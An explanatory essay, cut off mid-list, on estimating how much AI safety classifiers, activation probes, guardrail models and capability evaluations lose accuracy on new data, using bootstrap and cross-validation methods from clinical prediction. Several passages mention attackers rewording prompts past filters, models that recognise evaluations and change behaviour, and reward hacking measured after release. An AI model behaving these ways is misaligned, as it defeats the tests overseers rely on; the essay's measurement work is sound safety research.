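# Estimating how much AI safety classifiers and dangerous-capability evaluations shrink on new data

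## What shrinkage on new data means and how to express it

Shrinkage is the drop from the performance that developers report for a tool to its performance on new data. (Statisticians also use the word for a separate concept, a remedy against overfitting.) Shrinkage can affect any tool built on one set of examples and applied to another, including several that AI safety now depends on. If a developer reports that its safety classifier catches 95% of harmful prompts, the classifier will usually catch less than 95% of next month's harmful prompts. How much less depends on how the developer arrived at the figure. A careful user subtracts an amount, called the discount, from the reported figure in advance.

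Real reports contain figures much like this one. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety document for an AI agent that browses the web and runs code, describes a two-stage filter against biological misuse. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology. OpenAI set it to catch at least 95% of them and reported that it caught 96.0%. A slower model then judges whether the biology is dangerous, and on a deliberately hard set of examples it caught 83.8%. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's model Claude assess its own conversations for misuse. Claude flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones.

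These percentages are shares of different sets: biology conversations with synthetic labels, hard cases that biologists labelled by hand, and conversations that another classifier had already selected. None is a share of the harmful prompts that users will send in the future.

### The tools and their scores

A probe is a small classifier that developers train on a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes built to spot requests for help with cyberattacks. The probe turns the activations into a score, and if the score exceeds a chosen threshold, the system can intervene before the model continues. Probes add little computation because the model has to compute its activations anyway. Companies already use them in live products. For example, OpenAI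 serves some GPT-5.6 models with activation classifiers that can stop an unsafe answer partway through generation.

A guardrail model is a separate model, often itself a language model, that labels prompts or replies as allowed or forbidden. It is also called a refusal classifier when its label decides whether the user gets a refusal. *UniGuard* (2026), which compares a new guardrail with existing ones, names Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 3 as widely used examples.

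A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could enable severe harm. For example, OpenAI's threshold for "High" biological capability is whether a model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. The evaluation's score describes the model itself rather than a filter around it, such as a probe or guardrail.

The basic measures for a filter all come from one table of counts. Imagine a month with 10,000 prompts, of which 100 are harmful:

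| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 194 | 9,806 | 10,000 |

Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of harmful prompts that the classifier flags: 95 of 100, or 95%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that it flags: 99 of 9,900, or 1%. The base rate is the share of all prompts that are harmful, here also 1%. (Fewer than half of the 194 flags are correct, and the proportion gets worse as harm gets rarer.)

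Recall and the false positive rate both depend on where the developer sets the threshold, but AUROC does not. AUROC, which medical papers often call the C-statistic, is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For example, if three harmful prompts score 90, 70 and 40, and three harmless ones score 60, 35 and 30, the harmful prompt scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs (all except 40 and 60). The AUROC is therefore 8/9, or about 0.89.

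If every score is 25 points lower on next month's prompts, the order is unchanged and the AUROC is still 0.89. But with the threshold at 50, the classifier now flags one of the three harmful prompts instead of two, so recall halves. Users therefore can't work out from a published AUROC alone how many harmful prompts will get through, even if the AUROC stays the same on new data.

### Why scores fall

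Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, offer a useful piece of bookkeeping. They rebuilt the test sets of two famous image-recognition benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original recipes as closely as they could, and found that a wide range of models lost accuracy on the new versions. They then split the difference between the error rate on the old test set, $S$, and on the new one, $S'$, into three parts:

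$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'})$$

Here $L$ is an error rate, $D$ is the population of cases from which the old test set was drawn, and $D'$ is the population for the new one. The term $L_S - L_D$ measures how far developers have fitted their models to the items in the old test set. The term $L_D - L_{D'}$ measures how much the two populations differ in difficulty for the model, and $L_{D'} - L_{S'}$ is random sampling error in the new test set. The equation leaves out two other causes that matter for safety tools: scoring a classifier on its own training data, and people reacting to the classifier once it is running.

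**Chance** alone can change a score, especially on a small test set. With 10,000 test images, Recht and colleagues could estimate accuracy to within about one percentage point at 95% confidence. Safety test sets are often far smaller. If a classifier catches 95 of 100 harmful prompts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 89% to 98%, so chance could explain a score of 91% next month. Chance is as likely to raise a score as to lower it, and it produces a systematic fall on new data only when somebody picks the version that happened to score best.

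**Optimism** is the part of a score that comes from testing a classifier on the data used to build it. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) predicted deaths among trauma patients from 14 variables, ten of which were pure noise. They refitted the model on 500 random samples at each of several sample sizes. With all 20,207 patients, the C-statistic was 0.815. With small samples, the C-statistics of models tested on their own training data ranged from 0.7 to just under 1 and were too high on average. With very large samples, the optimism almost disappeared.

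Kramár and colleagues trained probes for 1,000 passes over the data and saw zero or mild overfitting on their validation sets, though they had other problems. One might have expected severe overfitting, since probes work from many activation values.

Adaptive overfitting happens when developers check each new version against the same test set and keep what scores well, so that their choices gradually fit that set. Contamination happens when test items, or close copies, are in the training data. OpenAI also uses "contamination" for cases where an agent finds the answers on the web during the test, which inflates the score in much the same way. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that one guardrail model's score fell from 91.0% on public prompts to 33.8% on newly written ones, and either cause might explain part of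 that drop.

**Distribution shift** means that the cases a classifier is used on differ from those it was built on. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones. In medicine, Collins and colleagues point to differences between hospitals in care, patients and how they define the outcome. Even a small shift can matter. Recht and colleagues tried to reproduce the original conditions in their experiment, and they attribute most of the drop in accuracy to slightly harder images.

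**People who change their behaviour.** Someone who wants help with a cyberattack will reword the request until it gets past the filter. Kramár and colleagues say their improvements did not significantly reduce the success of such adaptive attacks. This kind of fall has no natural size, because it depends on how hard people try. The medical evidence is rich on the other four causes but has least to offer on this one, because patients do not adjust their blood pressure to fool a risk score.

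Dangerous-capability evaluations have a related problem, which is that the model may react to being tested. According to the AAP press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, some models can now tell an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour accordingly.

### What each kind of test can reveal

A score is only as informative as the data behind it. The four common kinds of test expose different causes:

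| Test | Cases scored | Causes of a fall that it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent score | The training data | None |
| Internal validation | Data from the same source, by random split or resampling | Optimism |
| External validation | Data from a different source, place or time | Optimism and distribution shift; also adaptive overfitting and contamination, if the data are fresh |
| Use in deployment | Live traffic | All of them, as far as anyone can label the cases |

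Chance affects every row, and only a larger sample reduces it.

People most often overrate internal validation. Researchers commonly set aside a random 30% of their data, test on it, and call the result independent. Collins and colleagues call this a misnomer because both portions come from the same source. If every prompt in the source is short, every held-out prompt is short too, so the test cannot detect a weakness on long ones. Researchers may also be tempted to repeat the random split until they like the result. For small datasets, Collins and colleagues prefer resampling methods such as the bootstrap, which estimates the optimism so researchers can subtract it. The corrected figure still applies only to the population the data came from.

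Kramár and colleagues used a more demanding design. Of the nine kinds of error they measured on their test data, four concerned material that appeared nowhere in training: long stretches of ordinary traffic, long attacks, existing jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) and attacks from automated red teaming. They also chose thresholds on data that differed from the test sets, to avoid tuning them to the test. They did all this inside one company, but their design is much closer to external validation than to a random split.

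One good external result does not show that a model will perform as well in the user's setting next month, because it measures performance in only one new setting. Collins and colleagues expect performance to vary between places and periods, and conclude that nobody can prove a model is always valid.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used past ChatGPT conversations to forecast how OpenAI models would behave after release. They had an unreleased model write the next reply in each conversation and counted how often the replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release they ran the same graders on live conversations. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking (exploiting the way training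 hands out rewards), with a forecast of 1.7 cases per 100,000 and a real rate of 35.2. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated and live environments, and changes in what users asked for mattered less. The study measured rates of model misbehaviour, not classifier accuracy, so the factor of two to five does not carry over to classifiers. But even a sample of genuine recent traffic left gaps of that size, and the team could find them only by measuring again after release.

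Deployment data has its own weakness because it lacks correct labels. Zhang and colleagues' 78% is the share of the stronger classifier's flags that Claude matched, so it leaves out harmful conversations that both missed. Months without observed failures are weak evidence of reliability for the same reason. In a September 2026 update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI cautions that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

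### Choosing a unit

Once there are two scores, an old one and a new one, the obvious way to express shrinkage is to subtract. For AUROC this can mislead, because the scale effectively starts at 0.5. Retel Helmrich, Mikolić and colleagues (2022), in *Does poor methodological quality of prediction modeling studies translate to poor model performance?*, use the change as a share of above-chance performance:

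$$\text{change} = \frac{\text{new AUC} - \text{old AUC}}{\text{old AUC} - 0.5}$$

If guessing scores 0.50, a model that falls from 0.70 to 0.60 loses 10 points, which is half of its original 20-point advantage over guessing.

Scores can also rise on new data, which appears as a gain in the formula. Retel Helmrich and colleagues examined 245 external validations of 18 models that predict recovery from brain injury. The median change was a rise of 8% when the original study had a low risk of bias and a fall of 18% when the risk was high. Discounting every score would therefore have been wrong for many of the models from low-risk studies.

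There is another relative measure, the growth in errors, and it can rank the same falls quite differently. For AUROC an error is a pair in the wrong order, with the harmless case scoring higher:

| AUROC, old to new | Points lost | Above-chance performance lost | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 to 0.60 | 10 | 50% | 30% to 40% (1.3 times as many) |
| 0.95 to 0.85 | 10 | 22% | 5% to 15% (3 times as many) |
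| 0.99 to 0.98 | 1 | 2% | 1% to 2% (twice as many) |

The weak classifier in the top row loses the most by one measure and the least by the other. Both measures are correct, but they are useful for different classifiers. The share of above-chance performance shows whether the ranking still carries information, which is the main concern when a classifier was mediocre to start with. That is unlikely to be a problem for a classifier near the ceiling, where the increase in mistakes matters more. For example, a filter whose recall falls from 99% to 98% lets through twice as many harmful prompts.

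The best CIFAR-10 image classifier that Recht and colleagues tested fell from 98.4% accuracy on the original test set to 95.5% on a new one. They describe it as more robust than the others because it lost only 3 points, but its error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%. A much weaker model lost 12.5 points, falling from 85.6% to 73.1%, and its error rate nearly doubled, from 14.4% to 26.9%. The first model is the better choice for sorting photographs on either test set, but its original error rate was more misleading because it understated the new one by a larger factor.

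Very rare events also need ratios. The forecast for calculator hacking missed by only about 0.03 percentage points, but it was off by a factor of 21. A ratio can't be calculated when the old error count is zero, as it sometimes is in safety tests. ChatGPT agent scored 1.000 on violent illicit content in OpenAI's standard test of disallowed requests, and 0.933 on a newer set modelled on real conversations. (OpenAI made the newer set harder on purpose, so the gap overstates ordinary shrinkage.) Williams and colleagues deal with zeros by adding half a case to the count and one to the total, which turns no failures in 500 trials into a rate of 0.1%.

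A change in recall means little unless the false positive rate is reported with it, because recall has no fixed chance level and anyone can raise it by lowering the threshold. A filter that flags 1% of all prompts at random will catch about 1% of the harmful ones. Multiple-choice capability tests do have a chance level. With four options it is 25%, so a fall from 70% to 55% removes a third of the above-chance score. The safest practice is to report both the old and new raw figures, with the number of cases behind each, so that readers can calculate whichever measure suits their decision.

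A lower score also means different things for different tools. When a probe or a guardrail model scores lower on new data, the safeguard is worse than its users believed. A lower score on a new capability evaluation suggests that the model is less capable, and so less dangerous, than it had seemed. Routinely discounting capability scores would therefore risk understating the danger. OpenAI treats its capability results as a lower bound because better prompting or further training might bring out more capability than its testers saw, although leaked answers can also inflate the scores. It released ChatGPT agent with the safeguards for High biological capability switched on, while stating that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

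## Correcting for overfitting with the data in hand

Optimism is a natural starting point for a discount because developers can estimate it without collecting new examples. They use their existing dataset to imitate the step from old data to new. The methods come from medical statistics, where researchers may have a few hundred patients and no prospect of more. People who build probes often face the same limit on labelled prompts.

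### The bootstrap correction

The standard method, which the biostatistician Frank Harrell did much to spread, uses the bootstrap: drawing artificial samples from one's own data. Collins and colleagues set it out in seven steps. For a safety classifier they run like this:

1. Build the classifier on all the data and score it on the same data. This gives the apparent score.
2. Draw a random sample as large as the dataset, putting each example back after drawing it. Some examples will appear several times and others not at all.
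3. Repeat the whole building process on that sample, including the choice of layer, features, settings and alarm threshold.
4. Score the refitted classifier on its own sample and on the original data, and take the difference.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several hundred times.
6. Average the differences. The average is the estimated optimism.
7. Subtract it from the apparent score.

Each artificial sample is drawn from the original dataset roughly as that dataset was drawn from the population. The refitted classifier learns some chance patterns in its sample that don't help on the original data, so its performance drops there. The average drop estimates how much the real classifier's performance will fall on new cases from the same population. Collins and colleagues recommend at least 500 rounds, though 200 can be enough.

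Step 3 covers the whole process of building a classifier because the estimate applies to that process, not to one finished classifier. Suppose a developer tries a probe on each of 40 layers and keeps the best. If the bootstrap rounds refit only the winning layer, the estimated optimism will be too low because it leaves out the luck involved in picking that layer. Choices made without using the labels don't need to be repeated in each round.

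*Prediction of complications in early-onset pre-eclampsia (PREP)* (Thangaratinam, Allotey and colleagues, 2017) applied this procedure to a model that predicts complications of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure in pregnancy. The data covered 946 women, of whom 633 had a complication (including very early delivery) before leaving hospital. A panel of experts cut the list of possible predictors from 33 to 22 before anyone analysed the data, so the bootstrap did not need to include that step. An automatic procedure then dropped the weaker predictors by checking them against the outcomes, so the researchers repeated it in each of 100 bootstrap samples. The apparent C-statistic was 0.84 and the estimated optimism was about 0.02, giving a corrected figure of 0.82. The model therefore lost about 6% of its above-chance performance.

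That correction is small, as it should be, because the study had many complications for each candidate predictor and the researchers used a simple model.

### Cross-validation and nested cross-validation

In k-fold cross-validation, the developer divides the data into k equal groups, or folds, usually five or ten. They train the classifier on all the folds but one, score it on the remaining fold, and repeat until every fold has been the test set. The average score estimates performance on new data. Because no classifier is tested on examples it was trained on, the developer doesn't need to subtract a correction for overfitting. The estimate still depends on how the data are divided. Harrell's course notes, *Describing, Resampling, Validating, and Simplifying the Model*, recommend running ten-fold cross-validation 50 times with different divisions to get adequate precision.

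Plain cross-validation goes wrong when the developer also uses it to choose. With 40 layers and five settings to try on each, there are 200 candidate probes, and the best of 200 cross-validated scores is high partly by luck. (The same thing happens when people compare many variants on one test set.) Nested cross-validation removes this by putting one cross-validation inside another:

1. Set aside one outer fold.
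2. Run a complete cross-validation on the remaining data to choose the layer, the settings and the threshold.
3. Refit the chosen probe on all of the remaining data.
4. Score it once on the outer fold.
5. Repeat for every outer fold and average the scores.

With five folds at both levels, the 200 candidates need 5,000 fits, plus five final ones. That many fits would be infeasible for a large guardrail model, but a linear probe is practical because the developer can compute the activations once and store them. The selected layer may differ between outer folds, which is worth reporting because it means the best layer can't be determined from the data. To get the probe for actual use, the developer runs the inner procedure once more on the whole dataset.

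### The case against a single random split

A single random split is simpler, but it uses a small dataset poorly, because the classifier trains on fewer examples and the test set is still too small to estimate performance precisely.

In *Validation in prediction research* (2018), Steyerberg takes apart an extreme case, a leukaemia study with 54 patients. Its researchers built a model on 44 patients and tested it on the other ten, three of whom relapsed. The model separated the three from the seven perfectly. Steyerberg then simulated 100,000 tests of that size for models of known quality:

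| True C-statistic | Perfect score with 3 events | Worse than chance with 3 events | Middle 95% of scores with 100 events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 6% of tests | 15% of tests | 0.64 to 0.76 |
| 0.8 | 15% | 5% | 0.75 to 0.85 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 1% | 0.86 to 0.93 |

A mediocre model can therefore get a perfect score on three relapses. Steyerberg calls validation on samples this small "window-dressing" and recommends at least 100 events and 100 non-events, preferably more. A developer who holds back 20% of 150 harmful and 150 harmless prompts has only 30 harmful prompts to test on.

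Steyerberg's other example is a 70-gene test for breast cancer. In the first study, which used 78 patients for development and 19 for validation, women in the high-risk group had 18 times the risk of the others. The ratio was 5.1 in a later study of 295 women and 2.4 in a trial of 6,693.

Comparisons of the methods on large datasets support the same conclusion. Steyerberg, Harrell and colleagues (2001), in *Internal validation of predictive models*, drew samples of various sizes from the records of 40,830 heart-attack patients, built models on them, and checked each method's estimate against the patients outside the sample. Single splits gave estimates that were too low on average and varied a great deal, while bootstrap estimates were stable and nearly unbiased. Austin and Steyerberg (2017), in *Events per variable (EPV) and the relative performance of different strategies*, ran a similar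 comparison with 16,237 heart-failure patients and found that holding back half of the data harmed the estimate as much as discarding half of it. The raw apparent score, though too high, still had a smaller average squared error than the split-sample estimate.

The objection to splitting the data weakens as datasets grow, because the test set is then large enough to measure performance well and enough examples remain for training. Collins and colleagues also accept a split when a model takes too much compute to refit hundreds of times, provided both parts are very large. Refitting that often is usually impractical for fine-tuned guardrail models, but rarely for probes.

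### The calibration slope

Overfitting also makes a classifier overconfident. It pushes the estimated probabilities too far towards 0 and 1, because the classifier treats accidents of the training data as evidence. The calibration slope measures this. Let $s$ be the classifier's score for a case, expressed as log odds (the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the estimated probability). On new data, fit

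$$\log\frac{P(\text{harmful})}{1-P(\text{harmful})} = a + b\,s$$

The coefficient $b$ is the calibration slope. A value of 1 means the spread of the scores is right, and a value below 1 means they are too extreme. Developers can bootstrap the slope like any other performance measure. An ordinary logistic regression always has a slope of exactly 1 on its own training data, so the corrected slope is 1 minus the estimated optimism.

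They can then adjust the model by multiplying every coefficient by the corrected slope. Statisticians call this multiplier a uniform shrinkage factor, where "shrinkage" means reducing the coefficients rather than losing performance on new data. Thangaratinam and colleagues found an optimism of 0.14 in the slope, so they multiplied their coefficients by 0.86.

Multiplying the coefficients by 0.86 changes the probabilities but not the order of the scores, so the AUROC stays the same rather than falling by 14%. If a probe gives a prompt a 92% chance of being harmful, multiplying the log odds by 0.86 lowers it to 89%, and the prompt no longer sets off an alarm at 90%. Anyone who shrinks the coefficients therefore has to set the threshold again.

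The idea goes back to the statistician John Copas, who showed in 1983 why a fitted regression's predictions are too spread out for new cases and proposed shrinking them in advance. In 1990 Hans van Houwelingen and Saskia le Cessie suggested estimating the factor by cross-validation, an approach that Vach (2001), in *Cross Validation Calibration Based Shrinkage*, later examined in detail. They also gave a shortcut that needs no resampling at all:

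$$\text{shrinkage factor} \approx \frac{\chi^2 - p}{\chi^2}$$

Here $\chi^2$ is the model's likelihood-ratio chi-square, which measures how much better the model fits than one with no predictors, and $p$ is the number of predictors. Even a useless predictor raises $\chi^2$ by about 1 on average. So about $p$ of the total is due to chance, and the formula gives the remaining share. With $\chi^2 = 120$ and $p = 20$, the factor is 100/120, or 0.83.

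The formula is quick enough to use for checking other people's results, as long as $p$ counts every predictor the developers tried, not just those they kept. Dalmanoğlu, Ozdemir Al and Bağın (2026), in *A LASSO-Based Nomogram for Predicting Focal Complications in Brucellosis*, studied 355 patients with brucellosis, an infection that people catch from livestock. Of these patients, 92 had complications in particular organs. LASSO, a form of regression that sets weak coefficients to zero, kept 22 of the 32 candidate predictors. The researchers then cut these by hand to five and added age and sex. They reported a C-statistic of 0.782, or 0.762 after 1,000 bootstrap rounds, and a corrected slope of 0.894.

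The paper's fit statistics imply a chi-square of about 67. With the seven final predictors, the formula gives a slope of 0.90, almost exactly the one reported. With all 32 candidates it gives 0.52, which is too low because LASSO constrains the coefficients and some of the pruning ignored the outcomes. But the paper describes repeating only the LASSO and the regression in the bootstrap, and doesn't mention repeating the pruning. The reported correction seems to treat the seven predictors as if they had been known from the start, so the real slope is probably lower.

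The interval around the corrected C-statistic, 0.745 to 0.780, also looks too narrow. In Steyerberg's simulation, scores from 100 events ranged about 0.05 either side of the true value, and this study had 92 events. Bootstrapping the optimism measures the uncertainty in the correction but does not by itself account for chance variation in the apparent score.

Van Calster, van Smeden and Steyerberg found in simulations that shrinking the coefficients improves predictions on average but often works badly in individual datasets, especially where it is most needed. It therefore does not make up for a shortage of data. Van Houwelingen himself noted that the estimated factor can be far from the correct value, and that it tends to be high when it should be low. A low factor is best read as a sign that the model is too complex for its data.

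### A probe with more dimensions than examples

A probe might read 4,096 activation values from each of 300 labelled prompts, half of them harmful. A medical statistician would count 150 events for 4,096 predictors, or about 0.04 events per predictor. Austin and Steyerberg found that the bootstrap closely matched independent testing when there were about 20 or more events per predictor.

With more dimensions than examples, a linear classifier can almost always separate the two classes perfectly, whatever the labels are. The probe would therefore reach an apparent AUROC of 1 even if the 300 prompts were labeled at random. In a smaller example from Harrell's course notes, a linear regression with ten cases and nine predictors fits its data perfectly but explains almost nothing in new cases.

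The shortcut formula fails when the model separates the two classes perfectly. Logistic regression can then always improve its fit by making the coefficients larger, so they grow without limit and there is no final model to shrink. The chi-square reaches a maximum that depends only on the number of examples and the balance of the classes. For 300 balanced prompts, that maximum is $2 \times 300 \times \ln 2$, or about 416, whether the labels are real or random. The formula then gives a shrinkage factor of (416 − 4,096)/416, or about −8.8. The documentation on Quantargo for a software version of the formula advises building the model a different way when the factor is very small or negative.

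The ordinary bootstrap also fails, but less visibly. Each bootstrap sample contains about 63% of the original prompts at least once, and a probe that has memorised its sample will get those prompts right in step 4. Suppose it guesses on the other prompts and gets half of them right. Its accuracy will be 100% on its own sample and about 82% on the original data (63% plus half of the remaining 37%). The estimated optimism is then 18 points when the true optimism is 50, and the probe's "corrected" accuracy is 82% even though it does no better than chance on new prompts. Cross-validation avoids this problem because its test prompts are all new to the probe. Nested cross-validation is therefore the better choice for probes that separate their training data perfectly or nearly so.

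The usual remedy for the separation itself is regularisation, which adds a penalty for large coefficients. Ridge regression, for example, minimises

$$-\log L(\beta) + \lambda \sum_j \beta_j^2$$

where $L$ is the likelihood of the labels and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The coefficients stay finite, and directions in activation space that carry little information end up with almost no weight. The probe then behaves as if it had far fewer than 4,096 free parameters. Counting dimensions therefore says little about how badly a probe will overfit, which fits the mild overfitting that Kramár and colleagues saw.

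Regularisation requires the developer to choose $\lambda$ using the labels, so that choice belongs in the inner loop of the nested cross-validation. Regularisation already shrinks the coefficients, so multiplying them by 0.83 as well would shrink them twice. Sometimes it shrinks them too much, in which case the calibration slope is above 1. To find the slope, the developer collects the score each prompt received while it was in an outer test fold and fits the equation for $b$ to those scores.

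### Near-copies and templates

All of these methods assume that the examples are independent. This is mostly true of patients, but often not of safety prompts. A developer may write 30 templates ("explain how to make X at home") and fill each with ten substances to get 300 prompts, or a language model may write ten paraphrases of each of 30 seed requests.

With ordinary random folds, almost every test prompt then has near-copies in the training data. In five-fold cross-validation, even a prompt with only one near-copy has an 80% chance of having that copy in the training data. The probe can score well by recognising the template, so the developer learns little about how it handles a request in different words. Nested cross-validation doesn't fix this, because the leak affects both the inner and outer folds.

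The fix is to assign whole families of prompts to folds. A family should include:

- exact and near-exact copies
- every filling of one template
- paraphrases and translations of one seed
- turns from the same conversation
- the harmful and harmless versions of a matched pair.

If prompt A is a near-copy of B, and B of C, then all three belong in the same family, even if A and C look different. The bootstrap should likewise draw whole families instead of single prompts. Bootstrapping also creates exact copies of prompts, so a developer who tunes settings by cross-validation within each bootstrap round has to keep those copies in the same fold.

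Grouping usually makes the estimate lower and less certain, which is appropriate because the 300 prompts contain only 30 independent ideas. Here, Steyerberg's minimum of 100 events is better understood as 100 families of harmful prompts.

A simple check for leaks adapts a suggestion in Harrell's course notes to shuffle the outcomes at random. For families that have a single label, the check is to shuffle the labels between families, so that all the prompts in a family still share one, and rerun the cross-validation. The shuffled labels are unrelated to the prompts, so the average AUROC over many shuffles should be close to 0.5. If it is 0.8, the probe is recognising families that are split across folds, and the same leak inflated the original score.

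### Why this is the smallest defensible discount

Even a perfect correction for optimism only estimates performance on more data from the same source. Templates by the same author all reflect that author's idea of a harmful request, so cross-validation with grouped folds can't measure performance on requests that reflect someone else's.

Thangaratinam and colleagues had outside data, so they could check how much further performance fell beyond the bootstrap correction. They tested a reduced version of their model, without one blood measurement that the outside datasets lacked. Its C-statistic was 0.81 among 437 women from an international study and 0.75 among 211 women from a Dutch trial, compared with the full model's corrected 0.82 in the original data. The Dutch sample was small, and the confidence interval for its result runs from 0.64 to 0.86. A companion model, which predicted when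 complications would occur, had an apparent C-statistic of 0.77 and a corrected one of 0.75. Its reduced version scored 0.71 in the international study, with a calibration slope of 0.67, even though the researchers had already shrunk the coefficients to bring the slope to 1. The missing measurements may account for some of these losses, but the bootstrap correction accounted for only 0.02 of the companion model's total fall of 0.06.

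So if a probe has an AUROC of 0.97 on its training prompts and 0.91 in nested cross-validation with whole families held out, its developer has no good reason to report more than 0.91. This 0.06 correction doesn't account for new sources of prompts, new topics or users trying to get past the filter.

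## Correcting for repeated use of the same test set

Nested cross-validation removes the luck in a choice by having a computer repeat the choice in every fold, but many choices can't be repeated this way. Over several months, a team might rewrite the instructions for its guardrail model and keep the change because the score on the held-out prompts rises, then try a new base model and drop it because the score falls. The team never trains on the held-out prompts, but its choices gradually fit them, which is called adaptive overfitting. Nobody can rerun those months of judgement 500 times to measure the effect, so the correction has to come from theory, from records of what the team tried, or from new data.

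### Picking the best of many variants

The easiest case to calculate is a developer who tests many variants once each and keeps the best. Suppose the test set has 400 harmful prompts and every variant has a true recall of 80% at the same false positive rate. The standard error of each measured recall is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{400}} = 0.02$$

or 2 points. On average, the best of $k$ independent scores exceeds the truth by this standard error times the expected maximum of $k$ draws from a standard normal distribution. For 100 draws that maximum is about 2.5, so the winner looks about 5 points too good. It scores 85% and falls back to 80% on new prompts.

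| Variants tried | Inflation, 400 prompts | Same, with scores correlated at 0.75 | Inflation, 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 points | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 6.5 | 3.2 | 1.3 |

Correlation matters because variants of one classifier tend to make the same mistakes. A test set that happens to be easy for all of them doesn't help any one of them win. When each pair of scores has correlation $\rho$, the inflation shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. Two variants with 80% recall and independent errors would agree, by both being right or both being wrong, on 68% of the prompts. If they agree on 92%, the correlation is 0.75 and the inflation halves. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) compared 66 ImageNet classifiers and found an average agreement of 85%, where independent errors would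 have given 62%. That implies a correlation of roughly 0.6, which cuts the inflation by more than a third.

Real variants also differ in quality, so some of the winner's lead is genuine. A developer who has kept every variant's result on every prompt can separate the two with another use of the bootstrap:

1. Draw a bootstrap sample of 400 prompts (or of whole families, if prompts are related).
2. Find the variant with the best recall on that draw.
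3. Score that variant on the prompts that the draw missed.
4. Repeat several hundred times and average the scores from step 3.

The average estimates the winner's recall on new prompts and accounts for both correlation and real differences. It works only if the developer has kept the results of the abandoned variants.

Selection can inflate scores even when the test questions keep changing. Chatbot Arena is a public website that rates models by having users vote between the answers of two anonymous models. Singh, Nan and colleagues found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that the site let a few companies test variants privately and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a competing developer. They submitted two identical copies of a model and got ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. The margins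 of error were about 20 points each way, so the gap is ordinary noise, but a company that can discard the lower rating benefits from it. In a simulation, trying 20 variants raised the best rating by about 50 points. Some of that gain may be real, because the variants could differ in true skill.

### When each result guides the next choice

If the developer fixes all $k$ variants in advance, the largest error in their scores on $n$ test cases grows only as $\sqrt{\log k / n}$. Mania and colleagues calculate that 50,000 ImageNet images are enough to test more than 250,000 such models and keep every score within one point of its true value, with 95% probability. If each variant can depend on earlier scores, the error can grow much faster, as $\sqrt{k/n}$.

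*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) uses a deliberate attack to show how repeated use of a test set can inflate scores. The attacker repeatedly guesses all the test labels at random and learns the accuracy of each set of guesses. They keep the sets that scored above 50% and take a majority vote on each case. With 400 test cases and 100 sets of guesses, the sets they keep beat chance by about 2 points on average, and combining them by majority vote raises the score to about 61%. The best single set would score about 56%. With 400 sets, the vote reaches about 71% and the best single set only 57%. All of these would score 50% on new cases.

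Honest developers can do something similar when they combine features that each seemed to help on the test set. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst with 10,000 training cases, 10,000 held-out cases and 10,000 features that were pure noise. The analyst kept features whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets, then combined the 500 strongest. The resulting classifier scored over 63% on the held-out set, though its true accuracy was 50%.

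Their remedy, the reusable holdout, is an algorithm called Thresholdout that answers the developer's questions about the held-out set without revealing the data. The developer chooses a threshold $T$ (for example, 0.04), a noise level $\sigma$ and a budget $B$. The algorithm draws all its noise from a Laplace distribution symmetric around zero.

1. Add noise of scale $2\sigma$ to $T$.
2. For each new classifier, compute its score on the training set and on the held-out set.
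3. If the two scores differ by no more than the noisy threshold plus fresh noise of scale $4\sigma$, report the training score.
4. Otherwise report the held-out score plus noise of scale $\sigma$, reduce the budget by one and draw new noise for the threshold.
5. Stop answering when the budget reaches zero.

The developer learns little about the held-out set unless the classifier has overfitted. Until the budget runs out, all of up to $m$ answers are within $\tau$ of the truth with probability at least $1-\beta$, provided that the size of the held-out set is at least a constant times

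$$\frac{\ln(m/\beta)}{\tau^2} \cdot \min\left\{B,\ \sqrt{B \ln\frac{\ln(m/\beta)}{\tau}}\right\}$$

The first factor is roughly what $m$ questions fixed in advance would require. The second accounts for adaptivity and depends on how often the developer overfits rather than on how many questions they ask.

However, the theorem's constant is so large that answering 100 questions to within 5 points with 95% probability, on a budget of ten, requires about 55 million held-out cases. Dwork and colleagues say they did not intend the proof's settings for direct use. With looser settings, the algorithm prevented the overfitting in their simulation with only 10,000 cases. A probe that separates its training data perfectly has a training score of 100%, so nearly every question would use up some of the budget. But the theorem allows the comparison score to come from anywhere, so a developer could use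 the probe's cross-validated score instead.

The Ladder, Blum and Hardt's algorithm for competitions, is simpler:

1. Compute the new classifier's error rate on the hidden test set.
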